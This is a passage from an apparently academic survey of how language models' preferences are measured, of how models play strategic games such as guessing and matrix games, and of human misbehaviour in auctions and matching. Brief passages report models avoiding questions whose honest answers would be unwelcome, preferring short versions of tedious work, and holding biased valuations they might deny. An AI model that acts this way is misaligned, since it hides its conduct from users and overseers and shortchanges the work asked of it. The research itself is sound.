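*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes the largest claim for stable preferences in AI, based on a looser kind of test. The researchers asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers showed each pair in both orders and usually asked ten times.

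Since the answers varied, they fitted a utility function with noise. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the chance that a model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ converts its argument into a probability using the normal distribution. If two outcomes' average utilities differ by 1 and each utility has a variance of 0.5, the model picks the outcome with the higher average about 84% of the time.

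The fitted utilities predicted new choices more accurately for larger models. Preference cycles were also rarer in larger models, making up less than 1% of sampled triples in the largest. Random choices would produce cycles in 25% of triples.

To test expected utility, the researchers estimated how much a model valued a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100, and compared this with the average utility of its prizes. The difference shrank as models grew, including when the model had to supply the probabilities itself, for instance when comparing a Democratic victory in the 2028 US presidential election with victories by particular candidates. These are averages, so they could hide Allais-type patterns at particular probabilities.

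Preferences can satisfy the axioms at every moment and still change as time passes. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or another sum later, and found that OpenAI's GPT-4o discounted the future hyperbolically, as people tend to. Under hyperbolic discounting, the first month of delay matters more than the thirteenth. Suppose an agent divides the value of money by 1 + 0.1t if it arrives in t months. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,080 next month, which is worth only $982 to it. But it prefers $1,080 in thirteen months, worth $470, to $1,000 in twelve, worth $455. If the agent can reconsider after a year, it will take the $1,000 instead of waiting another month as it had planned.

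### Preferences produced by the question

A model that must answer A or B will appear to have a preference even if it has none. With less pressure to choose, it may stay neutral. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared the principles that models endorse with the choices they make in specific situations, but could not include Claude because it stayed neutral so consistently on the general questions.

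Mazeika and colleagues found a similar pattern in their forced-choice questions. When GPT-4o had no clear favourite, it tended to answer A whichever option came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B. The researchers interpreted this as indifference and averaged the answers across both orders. A model that always answers A then picks each option half the time, so the fitted utility function treats the pair as a tie. Averaging made the function better at predicting the models' other choices, which supports the interpretation.

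Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested it more directly by offering 12 models two identical investment portfolios. The models had to reply with a single letter, without reasoning first. Nine put more than 95% of their probability on one letter, on average. Anyone who saw only those answers would infer a strong preference for one portfolio, even though the two were identical.

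They then checked how often position decided choices between different portfolios by showing seven open models each pair in both orders. Position never decided the choice when one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. It decided 14% of choices in which a higher return came with more risk, and 42% of those in which the model's estimated utilities were equal. So position acts mostly as a tiebreaker. Researchers can remove its effect by averaging over both orders, but it can still affect the answer when someone asks an agent a question only once.

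Averaging also can't distinguish indifference from a gap in preferences, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, because either could produce a fifty-fifty split. An experimenter has to improve one option slightly and see whether the split changes.

### Improving one of the options

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, did improve the options, though they were looking for a more serious problem than gaps. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had an AI model write seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. One such ladder might run from a drug that slightly eases an illness to one that cures it. They had another model check the order, and kept 100 ladders.

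Each model then compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. If the model chooses the fourth version over some alternative half the time, it should choose the fifth over that alternative at least half the time. A ladder passes against an alternative if the model never chooses a version less often than the one before it. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family were as follows.

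| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning made every model more consistent, and the smallest model with reasoning was more consistent than the largest without it. But the largest model did worse than the middle one both with and without reasoning, so consistency didn't rise steadily with size as it had in *Utility Engineering*.

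The test is strict, because one small dip across the seven versions in the rate at which the model chooses the option counts as a failure. The rate may stay flat, so a failure means that improving the option made the model less likely to choose it. This is inconsistent if the model agrees that the new version is better, which is why the ladders had to be checked so carefully.

The two results can be reconciled. Most triples drawn from 500 very different outcomes are easy to rank. A model can prefer a kayak to an asteroid impact, for example, without having finely tuned values. Neighbouring versions on a ladder differ so slightly that a small error can reverse their order. The utility functions that Mazeika and colleagues fitted therefore probably describe a model's strong preferences well and its weak ones poorly. Many market choices depend on weak preferences, because competition tends to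 leave buyers with offers of similar value.

### Changing the wording

Mazeika and colleagues also translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, replaced the labels A and B with others such as "red" and "blue", and inserted the questions into long software tasks. The utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version barely changed. As with cycles, though, a ranking of 500 varied outcomes can stay much the same even if such changes affect choices between outcomes the model values about equally.

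Buchanan and Foster looked at closer choices. They described each portfolio by its expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in per cent, and fitted the utility function

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where a higher β means more aversion to risk. All 12 models were risk-averse, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011. To see what this range means, compare a safe portfolio with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% with a risky one whose figures are 10% and 30%. With β at 0.003, the safe portfolio is worth 5 − 0.003 × 125 = 4.6 and the risky one 10 − 0.003 × 1,000 = 7. With β at 0.011, they are worth 3.6 and −1. The preference switches at a β of about 0.0057.

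The models ranked portfolios well. They always favoured one that had both a higher return and a lower risk, and between 86% and 100% of the chains tested were free of cycles. The strength of their preferences was much less stable. Adding a third portfolio worse than both of the others should leave the odds between those two unchanged. This condition has a similar name to the independence axiom, but concerns the probability of each choice. Google's Gemma 4 scored 0.12 out of 1 on this test, which corresponds to a roughly fifteenfold change in the odds. Such a change often leaves the favourite the same, as when odds of 100 to 1 fall to about 7 to 1, but it would reverse the preference if the odds started at 3 to 1.

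Rewording the question without changing its content also shifted some models' attitudes to risk. The second wording below lists the figures compactly, and the third uses synonyms for words such as "choose".

| Model | β, original wording | β, compact list | β, synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
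| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |

Gemma 4 would favour the risky portfolio in my example under every wording. Ministral 3 would favour the safe one under the original wording and the risky one under the other two. The small Llama model had the best score of the 12 models on the test with the added portfolio, yet its β fell almost to zero when the figures appeared as a list. Its preferences between portfolios were already weak, so adding a third option could do little to change them.

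Emotional wording has stronger effects. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to feel even mild fear, it stopped gambling. When they told it to feel angry, it accepted some gambles that paid less on average than the guaranteed amount. A utility function that depends on the agent's mood can still be coherent, but someone else's text can change that mood.

Reasoning doesn't reliably remove these effects. Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain their thinking before choosing a portfolio. The bias towards one position became stronger in all four, and in one it also reversed direction. These were ordinary models with an added instruction, whereas Ajayi and colleagues and Tak and colleagues used models with a built-in reasoning mode, which may explain the different results.

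### From answers to actions

All of these models chose between descriptions of things they would never receive. To get closer to real decisions, some researchers have described a detailed situation and asked the model what it would do, which *Mind the Gap* (2026) counts as eliciting revealed preferences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues object in *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) that a model asked whether to divert an imaginary trolley still faces no consequences.

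In their own experiments, the researchers had 20 models carry out the tasks the models chose. In one, a model picked which of two questions to answer and then answered it. In another, it chose between two pieces of professional work, such as a task from finance or one from real estate, and began the one it chose. The researchers stopped this work after a few hundred words to save money, but the models didn't know this in advance.

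The models had clear preferences. The gap between each model's most and least favoured types of question was usually large enough to predict a 97% chance of choosing the favourite. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles among them. This result repeats the central finding of *Utility Engineering* with choices that have some consequence for the model. It is the best evidence so far that the trend isn't just a product of hypothetical questions. The researchers corrected for the position of the options, which strongly affected several models' choices.

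However, a task is a rather mild consequence. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would work for what they say they want. They promised models a highly preferred outcome, a disliked one or nothing in return for good work. The promises did not change the quality of the work in any task or model. Directly encouraging the models to do well improved it, so they had been capable of better work.

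This matters for mechanism design because a mechanism influences participants through the outcomes it gives them. A prize that a model picks in a questionnaire won't necessarily motivate it. But Zhou and Ackerman's result doesn't show that a model will ignore its owner's profit when told to pursue it, since that goal comes from the instructions.

Other attempts to predict behaviour from answers have had mixed success. When Mazeika and colleagues let models reply freely to questions such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60% of the time. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models playing games favoured their own payoff more, and seemed less concerned for others, than their questionnaire answers implied.

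Asking a model how it will behave isn't a good substitute for observing what it does. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that a model's answers about itself predicted its behaviour less accurately (a score of 0.24) than the answers other models gave about themselves (0.35). Asking a model about "capable AI agents in general" worked about as well as asking it about itself. The models' answers seem to reflect how AI tends to behave, but little of what makes each model different.

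### Consistent agents with the wrong aims

Suppose an agent has 12 to spend on shoes for its owner. A left shoe costs 1 and a right shoe costs 2. The agent always spends half its budget on each, so it buys six left shoes and three right ones, which make three pairs, when it could have bought four pairs. The agent still passes every GARP test with a perfect score, because spending equal amounts on two goods maximises the product of their quantities. It has a stable utility function, but not the same one as its owner, who wants as many pairs as possible.

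Andrews makes the same point about a proposal to train models on these tests. A developer would generate many budgets, let the model choose, and penalise it by 1 minus its CCEI, so no human would need to label the right answers. If the penalty fell to zero, the model's choices would fit some utility function, but the penalty would not influence which one. Andrews therefore recommends this training as an addition to other training.

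Studies of models' preferences have found many that developers probably did not want. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it might deny this if asked directly. The models that Wang and colleagues tested avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, and a user would never notice this if the model could choose its work. The models also preferred short versions of tedious tasks, and more capable models did so more strongly, although training often rewards models for doing tedious work. A model with more consistent preferences would act on these unwanted ones more reliably.

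Even a harmless utility function can be wrong for a particular owner. An agent that maximises average profit, as Qwen3-4B nearly did, would stake someone's entire savings on any gamble that paid more on average. Someone who can afford to lose the money might want that.

Developers can change a model's preferences by training it further. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the majority on new questions from 73.2% to 90.6%. The share of free replies in which it named its highest-utility option fell slightly, from 36.6% to 30.0%.

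Buchanan and Foster trained the same kind of model to have a chosen attitude to risk. For each pair of portfolios, they calculated V with the β they wanted and adjusted the model until the odds of its choices matched the difference in V. They aimed for a β of 0.0045 in one version and 0.0001 in another, and measured 0.00456 and 0.000087 on portfolios that weren't in the training data. Both versions treated identical portfolios almost equally, because the training penalised any bias towards a position. The test portfolios had the same format as the training ones, so an owner would still need to check that the agent was equally cautious when bidding in an auction.

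## How people and AI models play games, and the models of imperfect play

An agent with a stable utility function can still play a game badly, because its best move depends on what the other players do. In a Nash equilibrium, everyone predicts everyone else correctly and responds perfectly. Economists who study how people play have relaxed each of these two assumptions. In level-k reasoning, players respond perfectly to overly simple predictions of what others will do. In quantal response equilibrium, players predict each other correctly but sometimes choose worse options.

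### Guessing two-thirds of the average

Suppose everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the group's average. That target can't be higher than 66.7, so nobody should pick more than that. But if nobody does, the target can't be higher than 44.4, so nobody should pick more than that either. Repeating the argument eliminates every number except 0, so the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0.

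Level-k models assume that people stop after a few steps of reasoning about other players. Suppose players choose numbers from 0 to 100 and try to guess two-thirds of the average. A level-0 player picks at random, which gives 50 on average. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be at level 0 and guesses two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone else to be at level 1 and guesses 22.2. A level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)ᵏ. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) summarises three decades of experiments as showing that people most often guess around 33 or 22, while expert game theorists guess lower.

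It is odd for a level-2 player to think that everyone else is at exactly level 1. In a variant called the cognitive hierarchy, players expect a mixture of all the levels below their own. The share of players at level k is usually taken to be

f(k) = τᵏe^(−τ)/k!

where τ is the average level. If τ is 1.5, 22% of players are at level 0 and 33% are at level 1. A level-2 player thinks only these two groups exist, and so expects 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1. Their average guess would be 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, so the level-2 player guesses 26.7.

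| Level | Guess in the level-k model | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |

In a large group that matched the last column, the average guess would be about 33.5 and the target about 22. Anyone who guessed 0 would lose to the level-2 players.

### Why players miss the equilibrium

A person who guesses 22 may have stopped thinking after two steps, or may have worked out that the equilibrium is 0 and realised that the others wouldn't choose it. A player's level can therefore reflect either their own reasoning or their opinion of the other players' reasoning. In other games, a player may also depart from the equilibrium because they want something besides their own payoff, such as a fair result.

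Experimenters can separate these reasons by changing the game. With only two players, the lower guess always wins. If the guesses are 20 and 30, for example, the target is 16.7, which is closer to 20, so guessing 0 is a dominant strategy. *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) uses data from an earlier experiment of this kind, in which only 11.9% of students and 37.7% of professionals at conferences on economics and the psychology of decisions chose 0. Shrewd predictions about the opponent can't explain the other guesses, so most of these players had probably not understood the game.

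Comparing the ultimatum game with the dictator game helps separate generosity from strategy. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 tokens, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about tokens would accept a single one, so the proposer should offer 1. According to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), people typically offer 40 to 50. They may be generous or expect the responder to reject a low offer. In the dictator game, the responder cannot refuse, and people typically give 20 to 30. Generosity therefore seems to account for roughly 20 to 30 tokens of the ultimatum offer, and fear of rejection for the rest.

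### Mistakes that depend on their cost

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, let players make mistakes, but fewer of them when mistakes cost more. In the most common version, the probability of choosing option a is

P(a) = e^(λU(a)) / (sum of e^(λU(b)) over all options b)

Here U(a) is the expected utility of option a, given how the other players really behave, and λ is the player's precision. With two options, only the difference in utility matters. If one is better by 2 and λ is 1, the player chooses it with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. If it is better by only 0.2, the probability is 55%. A player with a λ of 0 chooses at random, and a player with a very high λ nearly always picks the best option.

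The formula is hard to apply because each player's expected utilities depend on the other players' probabilities. An equilibrium is a set of probabilities that stays the same when every player applies the formula to it. In the following game, Ann again picks the row and Bob picks the column. Its payoffs are in the same proportions as those of a game in Goeree and Holt (2001), *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*.

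| | Bob: left | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: top | 8, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Ann: bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Ann wants to end up at top-left or bottom-right, and Bob wants to avoid both. Let p be the probability that Ann plays top and q the probability that Bob plays left. Ann's expected gain from playing top instead of bottom is 8q − 1, and Bob's expected gain from playing left instead of right is 1 − 2p. In the Nash equilibrium both gains are zero, so q is 1/8 and p is 1/2.

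Ann's probability of playing top depends only on Bob's payoffs, because it has to keep Bob indifferent. If her prize for top-left fell from 8 to 2, she should still play top half the time. Most people find this hard to believe. With the large prize, 96% of Goeree and Holt's subjects played top.

Suppose both players have a λ of 1. If Bob chose at random, Ann's gain from top would be 3, and she would play it 95% of the time. Bob would then play left only 29% of the time. In response, Ann would lower her probability of top to 79%, and Bob would raise his probability of left to 36%. These adjustments continue until the probabilities settle at 84% for top and 33% for left.

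| Precision (λ) | Ann plays top | Bob plays left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 43% |
| 1 | 84% | 33% |
| 2 | 82% | 22% |
| 5 | 68% | 14% |
| Unlimited | 50% | 12.5% |

The model explains why a large prize attracts Ann to top. Bob doesn't avoid left reliably enough to offset the prize, so top is better for her. Level-k reasoning also predicts top, because a level-1 Ann expects Bob to choose at random, which makes top worth 4.5 on average and bottom only 1.5. One choice in one game can't show which model is right. Some mechanism designers now use such models instead of equilibrium when they write rules.

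### Fitting too much

If both players have the same precision λ, the model predicts that Ann plays top at most about 85% of the time, whatever the value of λ. So this version of the model can't produce the 96% that Goeree and Holt observed, at least if utility equals money. But if Ann's λ is about 1.5 and Bob's is 0.5, the model predicts 96%.

With two separate precisions, the model can match any behaviour in which Ann plays top more than half the time and Bob plays left between an eighth and a half of the time. That still rules out about four fifths of the possible combinations. But Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that the model can fit any behaviour in any game unless researchers add assumptions about how the errors arise. A good fit in one game is therefore weak evidence for the model. Estimating λ in some games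 and using it to predict play in others is a much better test.

The estimate also depends on the unit of payment, since λ is 100 times smaller if the same payoffs are written in cents instead of dollars. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) warns that a λ fitted to a language model is only a "fit statistic". This λ describes how sharply the model's choices respond to the payoffs the researcher assumed, and may not correspond to anything inside the model.

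Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proposed an alternative and tested it on 201,600 decisions by six of OpenAI's GPT-5 series models and on human data. Their version lets players' choices be correlated, and gives each action of each player its own limit on how much the player could gain by switching. It fitted all twelve human games better than the standard formula did, and fitted better overall when AI models played each other. But a game with two players and two actions each has four of these limits and only three independent frequencies to match, so the closer fit doesn't show that the new version better describes how people or AI models choose.

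### Language models in guessing games

Siting Estee Lu analysed guesses by nine early language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in the Economics and Business Review (2025). In a single round, the models reasoned at levels between 0 and 1, below most people. When the game was repeated and the models could see earlier results, most of them lowered their guesses towards 0, as people do.

This doesn't mean that they began to reason more deeply. A player who always guesses two-thirds of the previous round's average takes only one step of reasoning each time, but if everyone does this and the first average is 50, the guesses will fall to 6.6 by the sixth round.

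Kim had 28 models play the game in October 2025, with 50 attempts for each of three descriptions of the opponents. The table shows the median guesses of three models and the typical median of the 21 models that adjusted to their opponents.

| Model | Against people | Against other AI models | Against AI models "like you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33 | 33 | 33 |
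| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The 21 that adjusted | 20 | 0 | 0 |

All the dedicated reasoning models that Kim tested were among the 21. Many of them guessed 0 when told that they faced AI, so they could clearly reason beyond level 2. Tests against people alone would not have shown this, because the models guessed 20 against people, which looks like level-2 reasoning. They chose 20 because they expected people not to reach the equilibrium, and 20 is a good guess against people. GPT-4.1 nano always chose the equilibrium and would usually lose to them.

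Kim interprets the pattern as a sign of self-awareness because the average guesses were slightly lower still against models "like you". A simpler explanation is that the models expected AI, but not people, to calculate. The average guess was about 14 lower against AI than against people, and less than 2 lower again against AI "like you".

Trencsenyi and colleagues tried to make models guess as people do in the two-player game. They tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and the more capable Claude 3.7 Sonnet with various instructions, such as a detailed biography of the player. In its best set-up, Haiku's average was within 0.02 levels of the human average. Sonnet was usually at least one level away. But each model had twelve set-ups, so one might match by luck. Two groups can also have the same average even if their guesses are spread very differently.

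### Measuring depth in matrix games

In many games, a player's choice reveals little about their level. For example, everyone above level 0 defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so defecting shows only that a player has taken at least one step of reasoning. The 2026 paper *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* describes games designed so that players at different levels make different choices. It notes that telling levels apart matters for safety, because an agent that reasons more deeply can exploit one that doesn't.

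*Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses a model called truncated quantal response, which combines quantal response with the cognitive hierarchy. Players have different levels, as in the cognitive hierarchy, and a player at level k chooses with precision γk, so deeper thinkers also make fewer mistakes. Jia and colleagues had 22 language models play 13 games 30 times each, then estimated the average level τ and the scaling factor γ separately for every game.

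Three reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1, had the highest τ in most games. In one game with human data, 17 of the model set-ups did better than people. But the estimates of τ varied widely from game to game. For o1, τ was 4.7 in the basic competitive game and 0.14 in the basic mixed-motive game, a type that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.08 in the competitive game and 2.7 in the mixed-motive game. Asking Claude 3 Opus to think step by step raised its τ from 1.1 to 4.3 in the competitive game but lowered it from 3.4 to 0.3 in a game about cooperation.

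These swings make it hard to treat τ as a measure of general ability. The method may also misclassify unusual aims as shallow reasoning, because its formula includes only the player's own payoff. A model that cooperates out of concern for the other player therefore looks like one that can't work out the best move.

### The same percentage for different reasons

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, gave Ann and Bob's game to six recent models: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. When they could reason before answering, the models played top in Ann's position 95% to 99.7% of the time, almost exactly as people did.

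Foster then read a sample of their replies. In every sampled reply, Gemma and Qwen worked out the equilibrium probabilities correctly, then gave a reason for picking a single action. In one, Gemma wrote that it should be flipping a coin, then added "But since I have to pick one" and chose top. These models had reasoned far enough to find the equilibrium, but then failed to choose unpredictably.

The failure was even clearer when Ann's large prize was only 2, which made the two actions equally attractive. All six models picked whichever action the prompt listed first at least 96% of the time. Foster had varied the order, so the models still chose top about half the time overall, as the equilibrium requires. An experimenter who looked only at that total would have wrongly concluded that the models were randomising correctly.

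Foster also removed the game and told the models which probabilities to use. When the probabilities were unequal, Haiku and Gemini always chose the likelier action, even when told to choose it only two thirds of the time. Letting the models see their earlier choices made them balance their later ones to match the requested proportions. When told to choose each of two actions half the time, Gemma chose each exactly five times in all 48 of its ten-choice sequences. Independent coin flips would split evenly in only about 12 of them.

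With access to a random number generator, all six models came close to the prescribed probabilities. In the game itself, they could choose whether to use it. Haiku used it in nearly every decision and Luna in most, and both came close to the equilibrium. Gemma used it in 98% of decisions when the prize was 2 but in only 7% when the prize was larger. An opponent who had studied some of the models' choices could still earn about 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against every model except Haiku and Luna.

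Agents that use the same model would share its habits, so an opponent could learn them from one person's agent and use them against another's. These shared habits also limit what researchers can conclude when a model reproduces human averages, as *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) reports for cooperation games. Goeree and Holt's figure of 96% counts many people who each chose once, whereas a model's 96% comes from repeating a few prompts. The people and the model could respond very differently to a change in the rules.

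### Cooperation in stories and in tables

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, wrote 1,535 stories about risks from AI, each with the structure of a well-known game. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival country makes the same choice. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma because each country does better by building the weapons whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither built them than if both did. Cobben and colleagues tested 15 models, and each model played both sides.

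In the 490 Prisoner's Dilemma stories, both sides cooperated 47% of the time. The rate ranged from 98% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast. When the researchers showed only the payoffs, without the stories, the models chose the equilibrium about 91% of the time.

The models that cooperated in the stories could therefore mostly find the selfish choice, so a lack of reasoning explains little of their cooperation. Failure to extract the payoffs from the text also seems to explain little, because adding the numbers to the stories increased equilibrium play in the Prisoner's Dilemma and a similar game by only 7.7 percentage points on average. Most of the difference seems to come from other considerations that the stories introduce, such as an arms race that harms people outside the game. In replies from four models, arguments about everyone's welfare were more common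 when the result was good for both sides, and arguments about maximising one's own payoff were more common when it wasn't.

Instructions can remove these other aims. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six model set-ups to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas. In single rounds, all but the oldest model, GPT-4o, defected almost every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games. It sometimes recognised that an action was dominant but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable", which is a good idea in Ann and Bob's game but a mistake here.

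### Playing more than once

Repeating a game can make cooperation the best choice for a selfish player. In Tewolde and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. After each round there is an 80% chance of another, so a game lasts five rounds on average. If the other player cooperates until you defect and then always defects, cooperating throughout earns you an average of 10 points (2 × 5). Defecting from the start earns an average of 7 (3 in the first round, then 1 in each of the remaining four).

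The models responded to this incentive. On a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates, their average payoff across the four dilemmas rose from 0.07 in single rounds to 0.59 in repeated play. It reached only 0.23 to 0.32 when they faced a new partner each round and could see only that partner's record. Cooperation can be an equilibrium in both settings, but when partners change, it requires players to reward or punish someone for how they treated others. The models instead cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with those who had no record yet.

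Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, found a similar contrast in older models playing a range of games with two options per player. The models did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where GPT-4 never cooperated again after an opponent defected once. They did badly in the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to do the same thing but each prefers a different activity. The fair solution is to take turns, but GPT-4 failed to adapt to an opponent that did so. Asking it to predict the opponent's next move before choosing its own improved the results, including with human partners. GPT-4 could evidently make the prediction but didn't use it unless prompted, like the later models whose moves didn't match their stated beliefs.

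### Famous games and remembered answers

If models recall textbook answers, as Teo argues, all of these tests are harder to interpret. In the two-thirds game, a model could recall 0 as the equilibrium and 20 as a good guess against people, and choose between them according to the opponent. Tewolde and colleagues found that models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and suspect this is partly because it appears so often in training text. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) proposes that a model recognises the type of game and retrieves a suitable level of reasoning instead of computing one.

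The 91% result on Cobben and colleagues' payoff tables may therefore overstate what the models can work out. On the random two-option tables described earlier, a model chose correctly only 34% of the time. But the random tables may also have been harder, because random games often lack the dominant strategy that the Prisoner's Dilemma always has.

A fairer test would keep the reasoning the same and change the answer. Trencsenyi and colleagues disguised their guessing game and altered its numbers for this reason. An experimenter could also set the target at two-thirds of the average plus 10. The equilibrium is then 30, because two-thirds of 30 plus 10 is 30, and the guesses at successive levels of reasoning are 50, 43.3, 38.9 and so on. A model that works out the equilibrium will guess 30, while one that only remembers the famous answer will guess 0.

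## How human errors undo mechanisms that work on paper

A player who makes a mistake in a guessing game loses a small prize, but a mistake in an auction or a school match can also harm others, because the item or place may go to the wrong person. Economists have found that people make such mistakes even when honesty is a dominant strategy and their careers depend on the result.

### Overbidding in second-price auctions

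*Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values* (Levin, Kagel and Harstad, 1987) reports laboratory second-price auctions in which people tended to bid more than the item was worth to them, even though they knew exactly what it was worth. *Bidder Behaviour in First-, Second- and Third-Price Auctions* (Kagel and Levin, 1993) reports the same result in later experiments, where 62% of bids were above the bidder's value, 30% were within five cents of it and 8% were below it.

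Suppose you value an item at 20 but bid 24 in a second-price auction, and your only rival values it at 22 and bids 22. You win, pay 22 and lose 2. If you had bid 20, your rival would have won at a price of 20 and gained 2. Your mistake costs each of you 2. The seller gains 2 of that combined loss, and the other 2 is lost because the item went to the person who values it less.

People may keep overbidding because it rarely loses them money. Suppose an item in a second-price auction is worth 20 to you, and your only rival's bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40. A bid of 24 wins 60% of the time. In five out of six of those wins, the rival bid less than 20, so you make the same profit as if you had bid 20. In the remaining sixth, you lose 2 on average. Your profit averages 4.8 per auction, against 5 for honest bidding, so experience gives you little reason to change.

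The only extra auctions a bidder wins by overbidding are those where the price is more than the item is worth to them. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, quotes Levin and colleagues as calling this point "far from obvious from the sealed bid procedure". Overbidding also looks harmless beforehand, because a higher bid wins more often and the winner doesn't pay their own bid.

People overbid much less when the price rises openly and they only have to decide when to drop out. Misunderstanding probably explains most of the difference. Some economists suspect other motives, such as the pleasure of winning or a wish to make the winner pay more, but someone who simply enjoyed winning would also stay in too long when the price rises openly.

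### False rankings under deferred acceptance

Researchers can't usually tell whether a student's ranking of schools is honest, because they don't know what the student wants. They had a chance to check in Israel's graduate programmes in psychology, which began admitting students through a version of deferred acceptance in 2014. Some programmes offered places both with and without a scholarship, and applicants ranked the two as separate options. The scholarships had no conditions, and nobody else would see the lists, so almost everyone should have ranked the funded place above the unfunded one in the same programme.

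In *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer examined the 704 applicants' ranked lists from 2014 and 2015 that included an unfunded place in a programme that also offered funded places. In 137 of them (19.5%), the applicant had ranked the unfunded place above the funded one or left the funded one out. Master's scholarships were worth between about $2,000 and $23,000 a year. The organisers had told applicants in every email and letter that misstating their preferences could only hurt them.

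When the researchers asked applicants to explain their lists, most said their chances of funding were slim or they were trying to improve their chances of admission. This reasoning would make sense if first-round acceptances were final, as in the school example earlier. Under deferred acceptance, applicants can ask for the scholarship first without lowering their chances of getting the unfunded place.

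Applicants whom no programme was willing to admit were about twice as likely to submit one of these lists. They might have understood the rules less well, or they might have misreported because they expected to do badly. To separate the two, Hassidim and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people ranked four cash prizes and a random score determined who got first pick. Nearly 30% of the lists put the prizes in the wrong order. Misreporting was about 37 percentage points more common at the lowest score than at the highest. Since the scores were random, poor prospects must have caused some of the misreporting. *The mechanism is truthful, Why aren't you?* (Hassidim, Marciano and colleagues, 2017) reviewed evidence from several countries and found that people misreport more often if they have lower cognitive ability or expect stronger competition.

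The problem also exists in systems much older than Israel's. The United States has assigned new doctors to hospitals through versions of deferred acceptance since the early 1950s. Since 1998 it has used one based on the student-proposing form, and medical schools often advise students on how to use it. *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Rees-Jones, 2016) reports a 2012 survey of 579 students at 23 medical schools, taken after they had submitted their lists but before they knew the results. About 17% said their list didn't match their true preferences, including 5% who said they had chosen it strategically. Most of the others in that 17% mentioned family or location, and may have submitted honest lists but taken "preferences" to mean only their opinion of the training. The 5% is therefore a better estimate of how many misunderstood the rules, though some students may not have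 wanted to admit to a false list. Students with lower grades and test scores were more likely to submit strategic lists, and weaker evidence suggests the same of students applying to competitive specialties.

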